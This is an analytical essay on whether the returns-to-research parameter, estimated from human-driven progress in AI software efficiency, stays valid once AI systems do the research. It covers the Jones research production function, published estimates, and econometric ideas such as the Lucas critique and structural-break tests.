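# Whether returns to AI research estimated from human-driven progress hold once AI does the research

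## The research production function and why the returns to research matter

AI systems improve because developers run them on more computing hardware and because researchers find better software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn a given amount of hardware into a capable system. Economists describe the search for better software with a research production function, an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to research effort and the current level of technology. Forecasts of what happens once AI systems take over that search depend heavily on one number from the equation, the returns to research, written r. It is the number of times the technology doubles, in the long run, when cumulative research input doubles. The available estimates of r come from years in which people did the research.

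The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) forecast that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million, provided that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. They estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), and that an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on eight hours of research work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million, and allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

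To estimate how fast that workforce would make progress, Chan and colleagues use historical values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, who wrote for the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that AI progress would run ten times faster within about a year and a half "if r stayed at these levels" and no other bottleneck appeared. That is a large condition, because the values describe research by thousands of people and the forecast applies them to millions of machines.

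### The Jones equation

The equation behind nearly all of this work is short:

dA/dt = E^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the computing needed for a given AI capability halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold by that measure. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A is rising. E is research effort, the combined input of people, AI systems doing research, and computing for experiments, though many models count only the labour.

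The parallel exponent, λ, is the percentage rise in the rate of progress when research effort at a given time rises by one percent. λ is usually below 1, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the stepping-on-toes effect. Twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast further progress gets harder as A rises. Ord calls this effect fishing out, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

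Forecasters mostly want the growth rate of A, in percent per year, so they divide both sides by A. The growth rate is then E^λ · A^(−β), and a small example shows how it behaves. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, and a field with 100 researchers raises A by 40 percent a year. Expand the field to 400 people and growth doubles to 80 percent, since the square root of 4 is 2. Now go back to 100 researchers and wait until A has doubled. Growth has dropped to 20 percent, because every further percentage point costs twice as much work. To restore the original 40 percent, the field needs 400 people. One doubling of A has used up two doublings of staff, so r is one half, which is λ divided by β. The general formula is the same:

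r = λ/β

As long as people do the research, r determines how much progress hiring produces. A field with an r of 2 needs fewer new staff to keep up its pace than a field with an r of 0.5, but both slow down if hiring stops, because growth falls toward zero when E is constant and β is above zero.

The equation comes from *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), which was about whole industrialised economies rather than AI. Many growth models of the time had a "scale effect", in which a larger research workforce brought permanently faster growth, and Jones argued that the historical data contradicted it. In his modified model, new ideas can become harder to find, in which case steady growth requires a research workforce that keeps growing. As Ord explains it, Jones attributed the growth of that workforce to population growth.

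### What full automation does to the equation

Full automation means that AI systems can do every task in AI research at least as well as people at equal cost. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies might keep employing people in research for some time after that, because of regulation or slow adoption. The forecasts assume that companies hand the work over to AI.

Once they do, research effort no longer depends on hiring. Ord writes the new labour supply as computing power multiplied by efficiency. With a fixed stock of chips, an AI researcher that needs half the computing leaves room for a second one, so when A doubles, the workforce doubles too. In symbols, E = kA, where k is a constant that reflects the size of the chip stock. Putting this into the Jones equation gives

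dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β).

Whether progress accelerates depends on which exponent is larger. When λ exceeds β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises. When r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential. When r is below 1, the research workforce still grows, but the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows, so growth slows. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress driven by better software alone, with the stock of hardware roughly fixed.

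Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy version without exponents. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the doublings keep getting shorter. The dividing line is r = 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

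The table gives the length, in days, of successive doublings of A for three values of r, with λ set to 1. As in Forethought's main illustration, the first doubling after full automation takes a month.

| Doubling of A | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | 150 | 73 |

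Five doublings make a 32-fold improvement, so even the fading case, in which an r below 1 rules out a runaway, brings large gains in its first year. Forethought very roughly compares that 32-fold gain with the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today from hardware and software combined.

If the r = 3 column continued forever, the doublings would take a little over 80 days in total, and A would then be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this. The usual interpretation is that the curve may fit well over a long stretch of improvement and then stop fitting, as exponential curves do when they meet a limit. Chan and colleagues likewise accept that r must eventually drop below 1 because computation has physical limits, but how much progress would come first is an open question.

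The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. The exponent λ − β equals λ(1 − 1/r), so two fields with the same r can accelerate at quite different rates if their λ differs. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages over three subfields of AI, which put r at about 1.39. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months and leave progress running more than ten times as fast as at the start. However, a λ of 1.40 is peculiar because it means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the progress, the opposite of stepping on toes. With λ set to 1 and r unchanged, the same method gives about 23 months.

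The parallel exponent, λ, also determines how much progress speeds up at the moment of automation, when the workforce grows from thousands to millions. A thousandfold increase in effort speeds up progress a thousandfold if λ is 1 and about 32-fold if λ is 0.5. The 17-month calculation leaves out this initial speedup because it starts from the present doubling time.

Ord uses r for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β. His r is easy to confuse with the returns to research because both have a threshold of 1 and the two are equal when β is 1. For other values of β they usually differ. With λ = 1 and β = 1/3, for example, the returns to research are 3 and Ord's r is about 1.67.

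Economists applied the research production function to national economies some years before they applied it to AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) asked how AI would affect growth, including whether it could lead to a "singularity". They divided research into tasks and let machines take over a growing share. As long as some essential tasks still need people, those tasks limit the pace of research, and automation helps by concentrating a fixed number of researchers on fewer tasks. Once machines can do every task, that limit disappears and growth can become explosive, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The economists cautioned that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen but "it would not change what is in the pond", meaning that AI might improve the search for ideas without changing which ideas there are to find.

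*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) turned the approach into a forecasting model, using Jones-style equations to convert research spending into software and hardware progress while AI automates a growing share of the work. The median simulation takes about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this work by adding feedback between research sectors and from economic output to research budgets. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

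Most of these models treat λ and β as constants, but Cunningham and colleagues do not. They note that progress that sustains its own acceleration at one moment need not do so forever. The algebra also doesn't imply that the exponents stay the same when the researchers change.

### A mistaken estimate and a changed parameter

A forecast of this kind can be wrong because the forecaster misestimated r for the past, or because a correct estimate of past r does not hold after automation. People arguing about intelligence explosions often conflate these two problems, though quite different evidence bears on each.

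In steady growth, r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose A grew by 30 percent a year while the number of people publishing in the field grew by 20 percent. That gives an r of 1.5, which implies acceleration. But if much of the work came from engineers who never publish, and true effort grew by 40 percent, then r was actually 0.75. Chan and colleagues observe of the author counts in Ho and Whitfill's estimates that missing some researchers does not by itself bias the result. The estimate is wrong when the number of people left out grew at a different rate from the number counted, an error that better records would fix.

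Suppose the records were perfect and r really was 1.5 for human researchers, with λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6. Companies then replace the people with millions of copies of one AI system. Because the copies have the same training, they tend to have the same ideas and duplicate one another's work more than people did, so λ falls to 0.5. The returns to research are now 0.83, and progress fades. More data from the human years would not reveal this change, because 1.5 was correct for those years. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned that a relationship estimated under one set of conditions may change when the conditions do.

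Forethought openly infers future returns to research from past ones. It argues that forecasters can measure r now, from human work, because after full automation "we'll simply be in the special case" where AI systems supply the research. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that replacing human researchers with AI does not itself change r. Forethought does make one large adjustment for full automation, lowering its best guess for r from 1 to 4 to a range of 0.5 to 2 on the grounds that hardware would no longer be growing. The lower range straddles the threshold between acceleration and a fizzle, so a further modest change in either direction could decide which occurs.

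Ideas may also run out more slowly or more quickly for AI systems than for people, which would change β. Better tools have helped human researchers for decades, so the fitted exponent on A already includes some of that help. A forecaster who adds AI labour on top may count part of it twice. Estimates of λ come from research workforces that grew gradually. Chan and colleagues caution that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, well below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

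AI can also add effort in ways other than increasing the number of researchers. An AI researcher may think much faster than a person, and the Jones equation has no separate term for speed. It may also be more capable. Under E = kA, a more capable system counts as a larger number of the old ones, an assumption that Chan and colleagues themselves call "potentially questionable".

Computing power for experiments is part of both problems. It grew alongside the research workforce over the years the estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. In a software intelligence explosion, computing power would stop growing.

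## How returns to AI research are estimated from past progress

Researchers infer r from records of how much software improved and how much effort went into improving it. They can fit the Jones equation to these records if both are detailed, but if they know only the average growth rates, they can divide one rate by the other. Detailed records are rare in AI, so most published estimates of r come from this division or something close to it.

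### Fitting the Jones equation to computer chess

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare several ways of estimating r and try them on different kinds of software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers estimate how much each new version gains in Elo, the standard scale of playing strength, and know how much Elo the engine gains from extra computing. Erdil and colleagues use this information to convert Elo gains into growth in A, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling of A, which gives them 255 data points between 2013 and 2024. They measure research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

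Integrating the Jones equation over time gives a relationship between any two dates:

A₂^β − A₁^β = β · θ · (total of E^λ between the two dates)

Here θ is a constant that depends on the units. λ, β and θ are all unknown, so an analyst needs measurements of A on at least four dates, and more if the model includes random noise. Erdil and colleagues let the noise include occasional large jumps, because Stockfish made one in 2020 when it adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. A computer then searches for the exponents that make the recorded history most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

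The best fit to the chess data puts λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.825 (standard error 0.15). Because r is little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, the estimate suggests that progress would fizzle out but does not rule out acceleration. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives chess more weight than any other field because its data are the best.

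The chess data also give some evidence that effort mattered (p = 0.004 against the hypothesis that λ is zero). Erdil and colleagues could not reject that hypothesis for the whole US economy, even with 66 years of data. But people may put more effort into a chess project when gains look easy. The fit would then misjudge how much the effort achieved, and the researchers found no good way to correct for this. Tests are also closer to experiments than to hours of human thought, so the estimate is only indirect evidence about the returns to research labour.

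### Dividing one growth rate by another

The simpler method needs only two numbers. Write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_E for the growth rate of research effort. The Jones equation makes g_A equal to θ · E^λ · A^(−β). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to time gives

(rate of change of g_A) / g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

On a balanced growth path, A and E both grow at constant rates. The left-hand side is then zero, so λ · g_E = β · g_A, and rearranging gives

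r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

The formula gives r without requiring us to know either exponent separately. It also fits Forethought's definition of r in terms of cumulative research, because when effort grows exponentially, its running total grows at the same rate.

The ratio of A's growth rate to g_E equals r only on the balanced path, where A grows at r times g_E. If A is growing faster than that, the right-hand side of the differentiated equation is negative and growth slows toward the balanced rate. If A is growing more slowly, growth picks up. The ratio therefore overstates r when progress is slowing and understates r when progress is accelerating.

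Stockfish shows how large the error can be. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing grew by 23 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.4. That is almost three times the fitted value, and it is above the threshold while the fitted value is below it. With the fitted exponents, 23 percent growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year, so growth of 55 percent could not last. But near the balanced path, the gap between actual and sustainable growth closes at a rate of λ · g_E, which for chess is about 9 percent a year. At that rate, half the gap would remain after nearly eight years, and the record covers only eleven.

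Research inputs at AI companies have more than doubled each year, so even a λ of 0.5 would halve such a gap in little more than a year. The ratio is therefore less likely to be misleading there than in chess, provided the inputs and outputs are right.

### Estimates from a single growth rate

For most fields, the only output data is one average doubling time over several years. One number cannot determine three unknowns without outside assumptions, so Erdil and colleagues use Bayesian inference. They start from a prior, which is the spread of values they consider plausible before seeing the data, and they deliberately keep it vague. For r, the prior has a median of 1 and a 90 percent interval from 0.03 to 37.5. They then update it on the observed growth of A. They measure effort by the number of people who published on the subject, according to OpenAlex, a database of research papers.

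The table shows their results for four fields. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, SAT solvers work out whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of linear constraints.

| Field | Doubling time of A | r (median) | 90% interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
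| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

All four medians are above 1. The medians for vision and reinforcement learning are also close to the simple ratio, but this is weak confirmation because the researchers chose a prior in which steady exponential growth is the typical outcome. One data point is not enough to check whether the Jones equation fits.

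The highest estimate, for SAT solvers, has the weakest evidence. Its two-year doubling time combines a sentence in a paper's abstract, which reports that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware, with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware efficiency. The 9-month doubling time for computer vision comes from a statistical study, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4 to 25 months. Using 4 months would raise the simple ratio from 1.45 to about 3.3, and using 25 months would lower it to about 0.5.

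Ho and Whitfill, whose estimates Chan and colleagues use, repeated the exercise in 2025 and added language models. They say their proxy for effort was the number of published papers, while Chan and colleagues say it was the number of unique authors. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.26, with a 90 percent interval of 0.727 to 2.094. The interval for reinforcement learning is 0.380 to 2.708. Language models have the highest central estimate, 1.89, and the only interval entirely above 1, from 1.069 to 3.212.

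Ho and Whitfill estimated r for language models in two ways. The first estimate looks like decent evidence for acceleration in the field that matters most, but the second was lower.

### The same calculation with OpenAI's staff and computers

Counting papers leaves out much of what AI companies do, so Ho and Whitfill measured the inputs of one company, OpenAI, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 2025. They expressed growth rates in natural logarithms, so a rate of 1.1 a year means tripling. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at 1.3 a year (almost fourfold), and its staff grew at 0.85 a year (a factor of 2.3). For output, they used the training efficiency of language models across the field, which grew at about 1.1 a year.

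To add computing and staff together, they needed the elasticity of research effort with respect to computing, meaning the percentage rise in effort from one percent more computing. In a competitive market this should equal computing's share of research spending. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $1 billion for research computing and $700 million for salaries, a share of 59 percent. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a broader set of research costs, raises it to about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill took 0.67, the midpoint. On a balanced growth path,

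r = 1.1 / (0.67 · 1.3 + 0.33 · 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

The result is just under 1, before any reduction for the fixed stock of chips in a software intelligence explosion. Moving the computing share to either end of its range changes r only slightly, to 0.99 or 0.93. Leaving computing out entirely has a larger effect. Dividing the same measure of progress at the same companies by staff growth alone gives 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is back above the threshold.

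In the newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by laboratory staff growth of 0.86 to get an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Adding computing to the inputs, as Ho and Whitfill did, would lower r to 0.80.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running AI models, at 1.17 a year. The rest is split equally between the training efficiency of language models (0.99), the training efficiency of vision models (0.92), and a figure that counts only language-model improvements that help at any scale of computing (0.09). With the same staff growth, r would be about 1.4 using only the highest estimate and about 0.1 using only the lowest. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress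 would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion, more than all his other inputs combined.

### Forethought's adjustments

Forethought reached its higher range by starting from estimates like these and accounting for what they omit. For computer vision, it started from Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 1.4. As a rough outside check, it compared the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28 percent a year, with growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The ratio of the two gives an r of 4, which Forethought advises taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

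Forethought then made two upward adjustments. Most efficiency studies measure only the initial training of a model, not later improvements such as fine-tuning and the software that lets a model use tools. These improvements multiply the gains from better training, and Forethought suggests that including them could raise r by up to a factor of two. The studies also leave out new capabilities, as when developers turned a text predictor into a useful assistant, which might raise r by another factor of two. From all this, Forethought arrived at its range of 1 to 4, before reducing it to account for fixed hardware.

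Both factors of two are judgments rather than measurements. There is good reason to think the omitted gains are real, since one analysis found that individual improvements made after training often help as much in particular domains as a fivefold increase in training compute. But r depends on growth rates, so a one-off fivefold gain raises A without raising r for long. A lasting increase in r requires continued gains, and the growing number of people who produce them then also belongs in the denominator. Raising measured progress without revisiting measured effort will therefore tend to overstate r.

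The estimates also depend heavily on one another. Forethought relies on Erdil and colleagues, whose method Ho and Whitfill reuse. Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill, and Tadepalli takes part of his staff growth figure from Ho and Whitfill too. The results cluster between about 1 and 2, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the five studies were independent.

### Which researchers to count, and what they produced

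Ideas cross between fields, so it is hard to know whose effort produced a given advance. For example, language models contain residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, and this design drew heavily on work in computer vision. An estimate of research effort based on the number of language papers leaves out that work, just as one based on the size of OpenAI's staff leaves out the academic research the company draws on.

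Ho and Whitfill suspect that these spillovers make r look too low. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than AI companies' have, so including them would lower the measured growth of effort while leaving the growth of A unchanged. However, they acknowledge that ideas from outside the leading companies may be much less useful, because it is unclear whether those ideas work at the largest scales. If so, the narrow count may be more accurate.

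The choice of staff growth rate can affect r more than anything else in the calculation. Tadepalli's figure for staff growth at leading laboratories is equivalent to 136 percent a year, but he reports that research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 percent. Dividing his efficiency growth by the slower rate would give an r of about 4.4 instead of 1.07, and neither rate is obviously the right one to use.

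Counts of papers or authors have a similar problem, because they depend on how the field is defined. Ho and Whitfill count a paper as language-model research if OpenAlex labels it as both natural language processing and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. A linguist who switched from older methods to neural networks would therefore count as new effort, although she had worked on language all along. New fields also start from a low base, so narrow counts can grow much faster than broad ones, which lowers estimates of r. Chan and colleagues note that such errors can bias estimates of r in either direction.

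On the output side, a single average growth rate doesn't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down, so researchers assume the rate was constant. Ho and Whitfill consider the evidence for this assumption quite weak, and they suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If so, the division understates r for the same reason that it overstated r in chess.

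A more basic problem is that most studies measure the wrong kind of efficiency for the feedback loop. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing is needed for inference, which means running a trained model. The estimates for vision and language models instead use the computing needed to train one. The reinforcement learning estimates use sample efficiency, or how much practice a system needs, which is even less directly related to the size of an AI workforce. Better training can produce more capable AI researchers, but converting that capability into a number of researchers requires a separate assumption.

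*The Price of Progress* (2025) provides some direct evidence on inference. It compares the prices of open models, which anyone can host, so that competition keeps profit margins from distorting the trend. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. That is close to the rate for training, which lends some support to the existing estimates of r. But the estimate Tadepalli uses from this work is uncertain. It is 3.2-fold a year on a test of graduate-level science questions, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, and it comes from a small set of models over less than two years. If his figure for staff growth is held fixed, that interval corresponds to values of r from 0.5 to 2.2.

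Prices also fall when developers use more compute to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run. This lets a given set of chips run more AI researchers, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep increasing its training compute indefinitely.

### Why the ratio is easier to estimate than the exponents

Even perfect records might not reveal λ and β separately. Suppose that effort and A both double every year. This history fits exactly if λ and β are both 1, and also if they are both 0.5. With the higher values, extra researchers help more, but problems also get harder faster. As long as both series grow steadily, these two effects offset each other in the same way every year, so no amount of data can separate them.

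In the US economic data that Erdil and colleagues examined, research effort and productivity have a correlation of 0.974, which makes it hard to estimate their exponents separately. Statisticians call this problem multicollinearity. For separating the exponents, the 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent observations. The exponents were easier to separate for the chess engine Stockfish, because the amount of testing on it rose and fell in ways that did not track its efficiency so closely.

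For computer vision, the 90 percent interval runs from 0.29 to 6.02 for λ and from 0.22 to 4.05 for β. The top of each interval is about twenty times the bottom, compared with only three times for r.

The ratio of the exponents determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them. After full automation, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). In the 17-month calculation by Chan and colleagues, the difference is 0.39, so each doubling makes growth 1.31 times as fast. A tenfold speedup then takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine.

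Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39 and would fit the historical growth rates just as well. But the difference between the exponents falls to 0.195, so a tenfold speedup takes twice as many doublings and arrives after about 32 months. The table repeats the calculation for four values of λ, with β set to keep r the same. The last row uses the λ from computer chess.

| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until progress is ten times faster |
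|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 32 |
| 0.39 | 0.28 | 1.39 | 93% | 56 |

The 17-month figure is therefore at the fast end of what an r of 1.39 allows, and it depends on the least plausible λ in the table. Ho and Whitfill concede that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, but they attribute the estimate to a lack of data and hope the ratio is still sound.

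The prior is a likely explanation. Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β the same prior, with a median of 1 and no upper limit. For vision, the growth rates imply that r, the ratio of λ to β, is about 1.4, so the update has to raise λ, lower β, or both, and the data hardly favour one over the other. The update left β at 0.99 and raised λ to 1.41. Most economists would expect λ to be below 1. A prior that kept it there could have produced a similar r with a smaller β, implying a slower explosion.

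The missing exponents also make it harder to revise r for AI researchers. Suppose an experiment found a λ of 0.6 for a workforce of AI agents, and β stayed the same as in the human years. The historical r of 1.39 is compatible with a β of either 1.01 or 0.505. In the first case, r for the AI workforce would be 0.59 and progress would slow down, while in the second it would be 1.19 and progress would accelerate.

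## The Lucas critique, structural breaks and what has to stay fixed

To apply an estimate of r to AI researchers, forecasters need to know which parts of the fitted relationship depend on who does the research. Economists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when a well-known relationship between inflation and unemployment stopped holding.

### Lucas and the Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is the historical pattern of low unemployment when inflation is high. The main forecasting models of the time included it, and simulations with these models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In 1976, Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations gave no useful information about the effects of a new policy, however well the models had forecast the past.

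His example uses output in place of unemployment. Firms sell in many separate markets, and each firm sees only its own price. When that price rises unexpectedly, the firm can't tell whether demand for its product has gone up, which is a reason to produce more, or whether all prices are rising, which is not. So it attributes a share of the surprise, w, to its own market. Adding up all the firms gives

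output above normal = c · w · (actual inflation − expected inflation)

where c measures how strongly firms respond to a better relative price. The share w depends on how much prices in single markets vary compared with the general price level:

w = local variance / (local variance + general variance)

Suppose c is 2, the two variances are equal, and firms expect 2 percent inflation. Then w is one half, and each extra point of inflation goes with one extra percent of output. A statistician studying these years will find that output above normal equals inflation minus 2, and the equation will fit well. A government might conclude that 5 percent inflation would keep output 3 percent above normal forever. But once firms expect 5 percent, the extra output disappears. The slope of the equation is still 1, but its constant moves from −2 to −5. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic,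 so that the general variance triples, w falls to one quarter and the slope falls to one half.

Lucas's objection applies even when the statistician has estimated the old relationship correctly. He stated explicitly that it concerned the difference between the true relationships before and after a policy change. That difference can be large. He calculated that an investment tax credit that lasts a year at a time, with about five years between credits, might stimulate 4.5 times as much investment as an analyst would predict by assuming that firms expect the credit to be permanent.

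Lucas reasoned that the parameters of economic models reflect people's decisions, and that people decide differently when their circumstances change. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". Short-term forecasts can still be good because forecasters keep adjusting their equations to recent errors, but Lucas thought this success was no evidence of what would happen under a different policy.

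### Relations that survive a change

The economist Trygve Haavelmo had made a more general version of this point in 1944. He imagined someone testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the accelerator pedal. The resulting curve might be accurate enough to drive the car at a chosen speed, but it would fail as soon as any part of the engine changed. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold, because they describe parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens elsewhere. Haavelmo called such relations autonomous, and he considered a relation more autonomous if it would hold under a wider range of changes.

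Autonomy in this sense is invariance to a stated set of changes, so calling a parameter invariant means little without saying which changes it is invariant to. The returns to research might stay the same if salaries doubled but change if the staff were replaced. Haavelmo also argued that a relation derived by combining several others can't be more autonomous than the ones that went into it. An r calculated by dividing one growth rate by another is derived in this way, and it depends on how people divide up research, how quickly problems get harder, and how fast tools and computing improved over the same years.

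In *Exogeneity* (1983), Engle, Hendry and Richard gave economists a way to test for invariance. They split the joint behaviour of two variables, x and y, into a model of how x evolves and a model of y given x. They call x "super exogenous" if the parameters of the model of y stay the same when the process behind x changes. To test this, a statistician looks for dates when the behaviour of x changed, perhaps because a central bank adopted a new policy, then checks whether the model of y changed on the same dates. If it did not, the model has held under at least that kind of change.

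In AI research, x would be research effort and y would be progress. The pace of companies' hiring has varied, so in principle a statistician could test whether λ and β are invariant to it. But no test on data from years when people did all the research can establish that λ and β are invariant to AI replacing those people, because the data include no such change.

### Finding a break in the data

Once AI systems have done some of the research, statisticians can look for a structural break, a change in the parameters at some date. The classic test, published by the economist Gregory Chow in 1960, compares how well one set of parameters fits the whole record with how well two sets fit it, one before a suspected date and one after.

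Suppose A grows by 30, 50, 40 and 40 percent in four years of human research, and by 50, 70, 60 and 60 percent in the four years after AI agents join in. The simplest model is a constant average. The average for all eight years is 50 percent, and the squared errors around it add up to 1,200. With separate averages of 40 and 60 percent, the squared errors add up to only 400. Splitting a record nearly always improves the fit, so the statistician compares the improvement with the noise that remains:

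F = [(1,200 − 400) / 1] / [400 / (8 − 2)] = 12

The 1 is the number of extra parameters, and 8 − 2 is the number of observations minus the number of averages. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 5.99 only one time in twenty, so a value of 12 is good evidence of a break.

Now suppose the statistician runs the test after only two years of AI research, with growth of 50 and 70 percent. The two averages are the same as before, but F is 5.3, below the smaller sample's threshold of 7.7, so the test misses a shift of the same size. Any break caused by automation would be near the end of the record. McCracken, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, found in simulations that tests for breaks close to either end of a sample sometimes need a lot of data to work reasonably well.

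A test for a structural break in the research production function has to use the equation that links effort to progress, because the growth of A can jump when effort grows faster, even if the function hasn't changed. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, distinguishes a full break, which changes every coefficient, from a partial break, which changes only some. Automation could cause a partial break by lowering λ without affecting β.

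The Chow test also requires a known break date, but AI has entered research gradually. An analyst could try every date and report the largest F, but the largest of many results will often be high by chance. Donald Andrews calculated the higher thresholds this search requires. In large samples with one parameter, the usual threshold is 3.84, and it rises to almost 9 if the analyst searches the middle 70 percent of the record. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks by choosing the dates that minimize the total squared error. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests for unknown dates among the innovations that transformed applied work on time series. But these methods still need enough observations on both sides of each break, so they don't help much with a very recent change.

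### Does the critique matter in practice?

Economists widely accept Lucas's logic, but for a long time they had little evidence that it mattered in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and found "virtually no evidence" supporting the critique empirically. They also used super exogeneity tests to argue that British money demand had not behaved as the critique predicts, and cited many other studies with similar results. On this evidence, a forecaster might reasonably keep using an old estimate in a new regime until it fails.

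Later work casts doubt on the tests. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied the super exogeneity test to a simulated economy and concluded that the test can't detect the critique's effects in small samples. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found in simulations that a change in central bank policy altered the size of the economy's random fluctuations as well as the coefficients. The usual tests assume that the fluctuations stay the same size, so they often missed the change in coefficients. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found that the critique did matter for the shift in American monetary policy in the early 1980s.

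Failing to find a break is therefore weak evidence that a relationship is invariant, especially in a short record. The policy changes in these studies may also have been too small to alter behaviour much, which Lubik and Surico discuss as one explanation for the lack of evidence for breaks. Replacing an entire research workforce with AI is a much larger change, so the stability of economic models in these studies gives little reason to expect r to stay fixed.

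However, a more detailed theory may not be more stable than a simple equation. Lucas's argument led economists to build models in which people look ahead and respond to policy. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some of these models were less stable across changes in monetary policy than simpler models that relied on past data. Similarly, a model of AI research with separate terms for creativity, speed and judgment might forecast worse than the Jones equation, even if it looks more fundamental.

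### Why errors in slopes usually do little damage

Some breaks harm forecasts far more than others. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) explain in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* that forecasts fail mainly because of location shifts, which are changes in the average level of the variable being forecast. A badly specified model rarely causes forecasts to fail by itself.

Suppose a model predicts growth of 40 percent a year when hiring is at its usual rate, plus half a point for every point hiring rises above that rate. If the effect of hiring rises to a full point, the forecasts get worse, but the errors largely cancel out because hiring is sometimes above its usual rate and sometimes below it. If average growth instead moves to 60 percent, every forecast is 20 points too low. The Phillips curve failed in this second way when expected inflation rose, because the constant moved while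 the slope stayed at 1.

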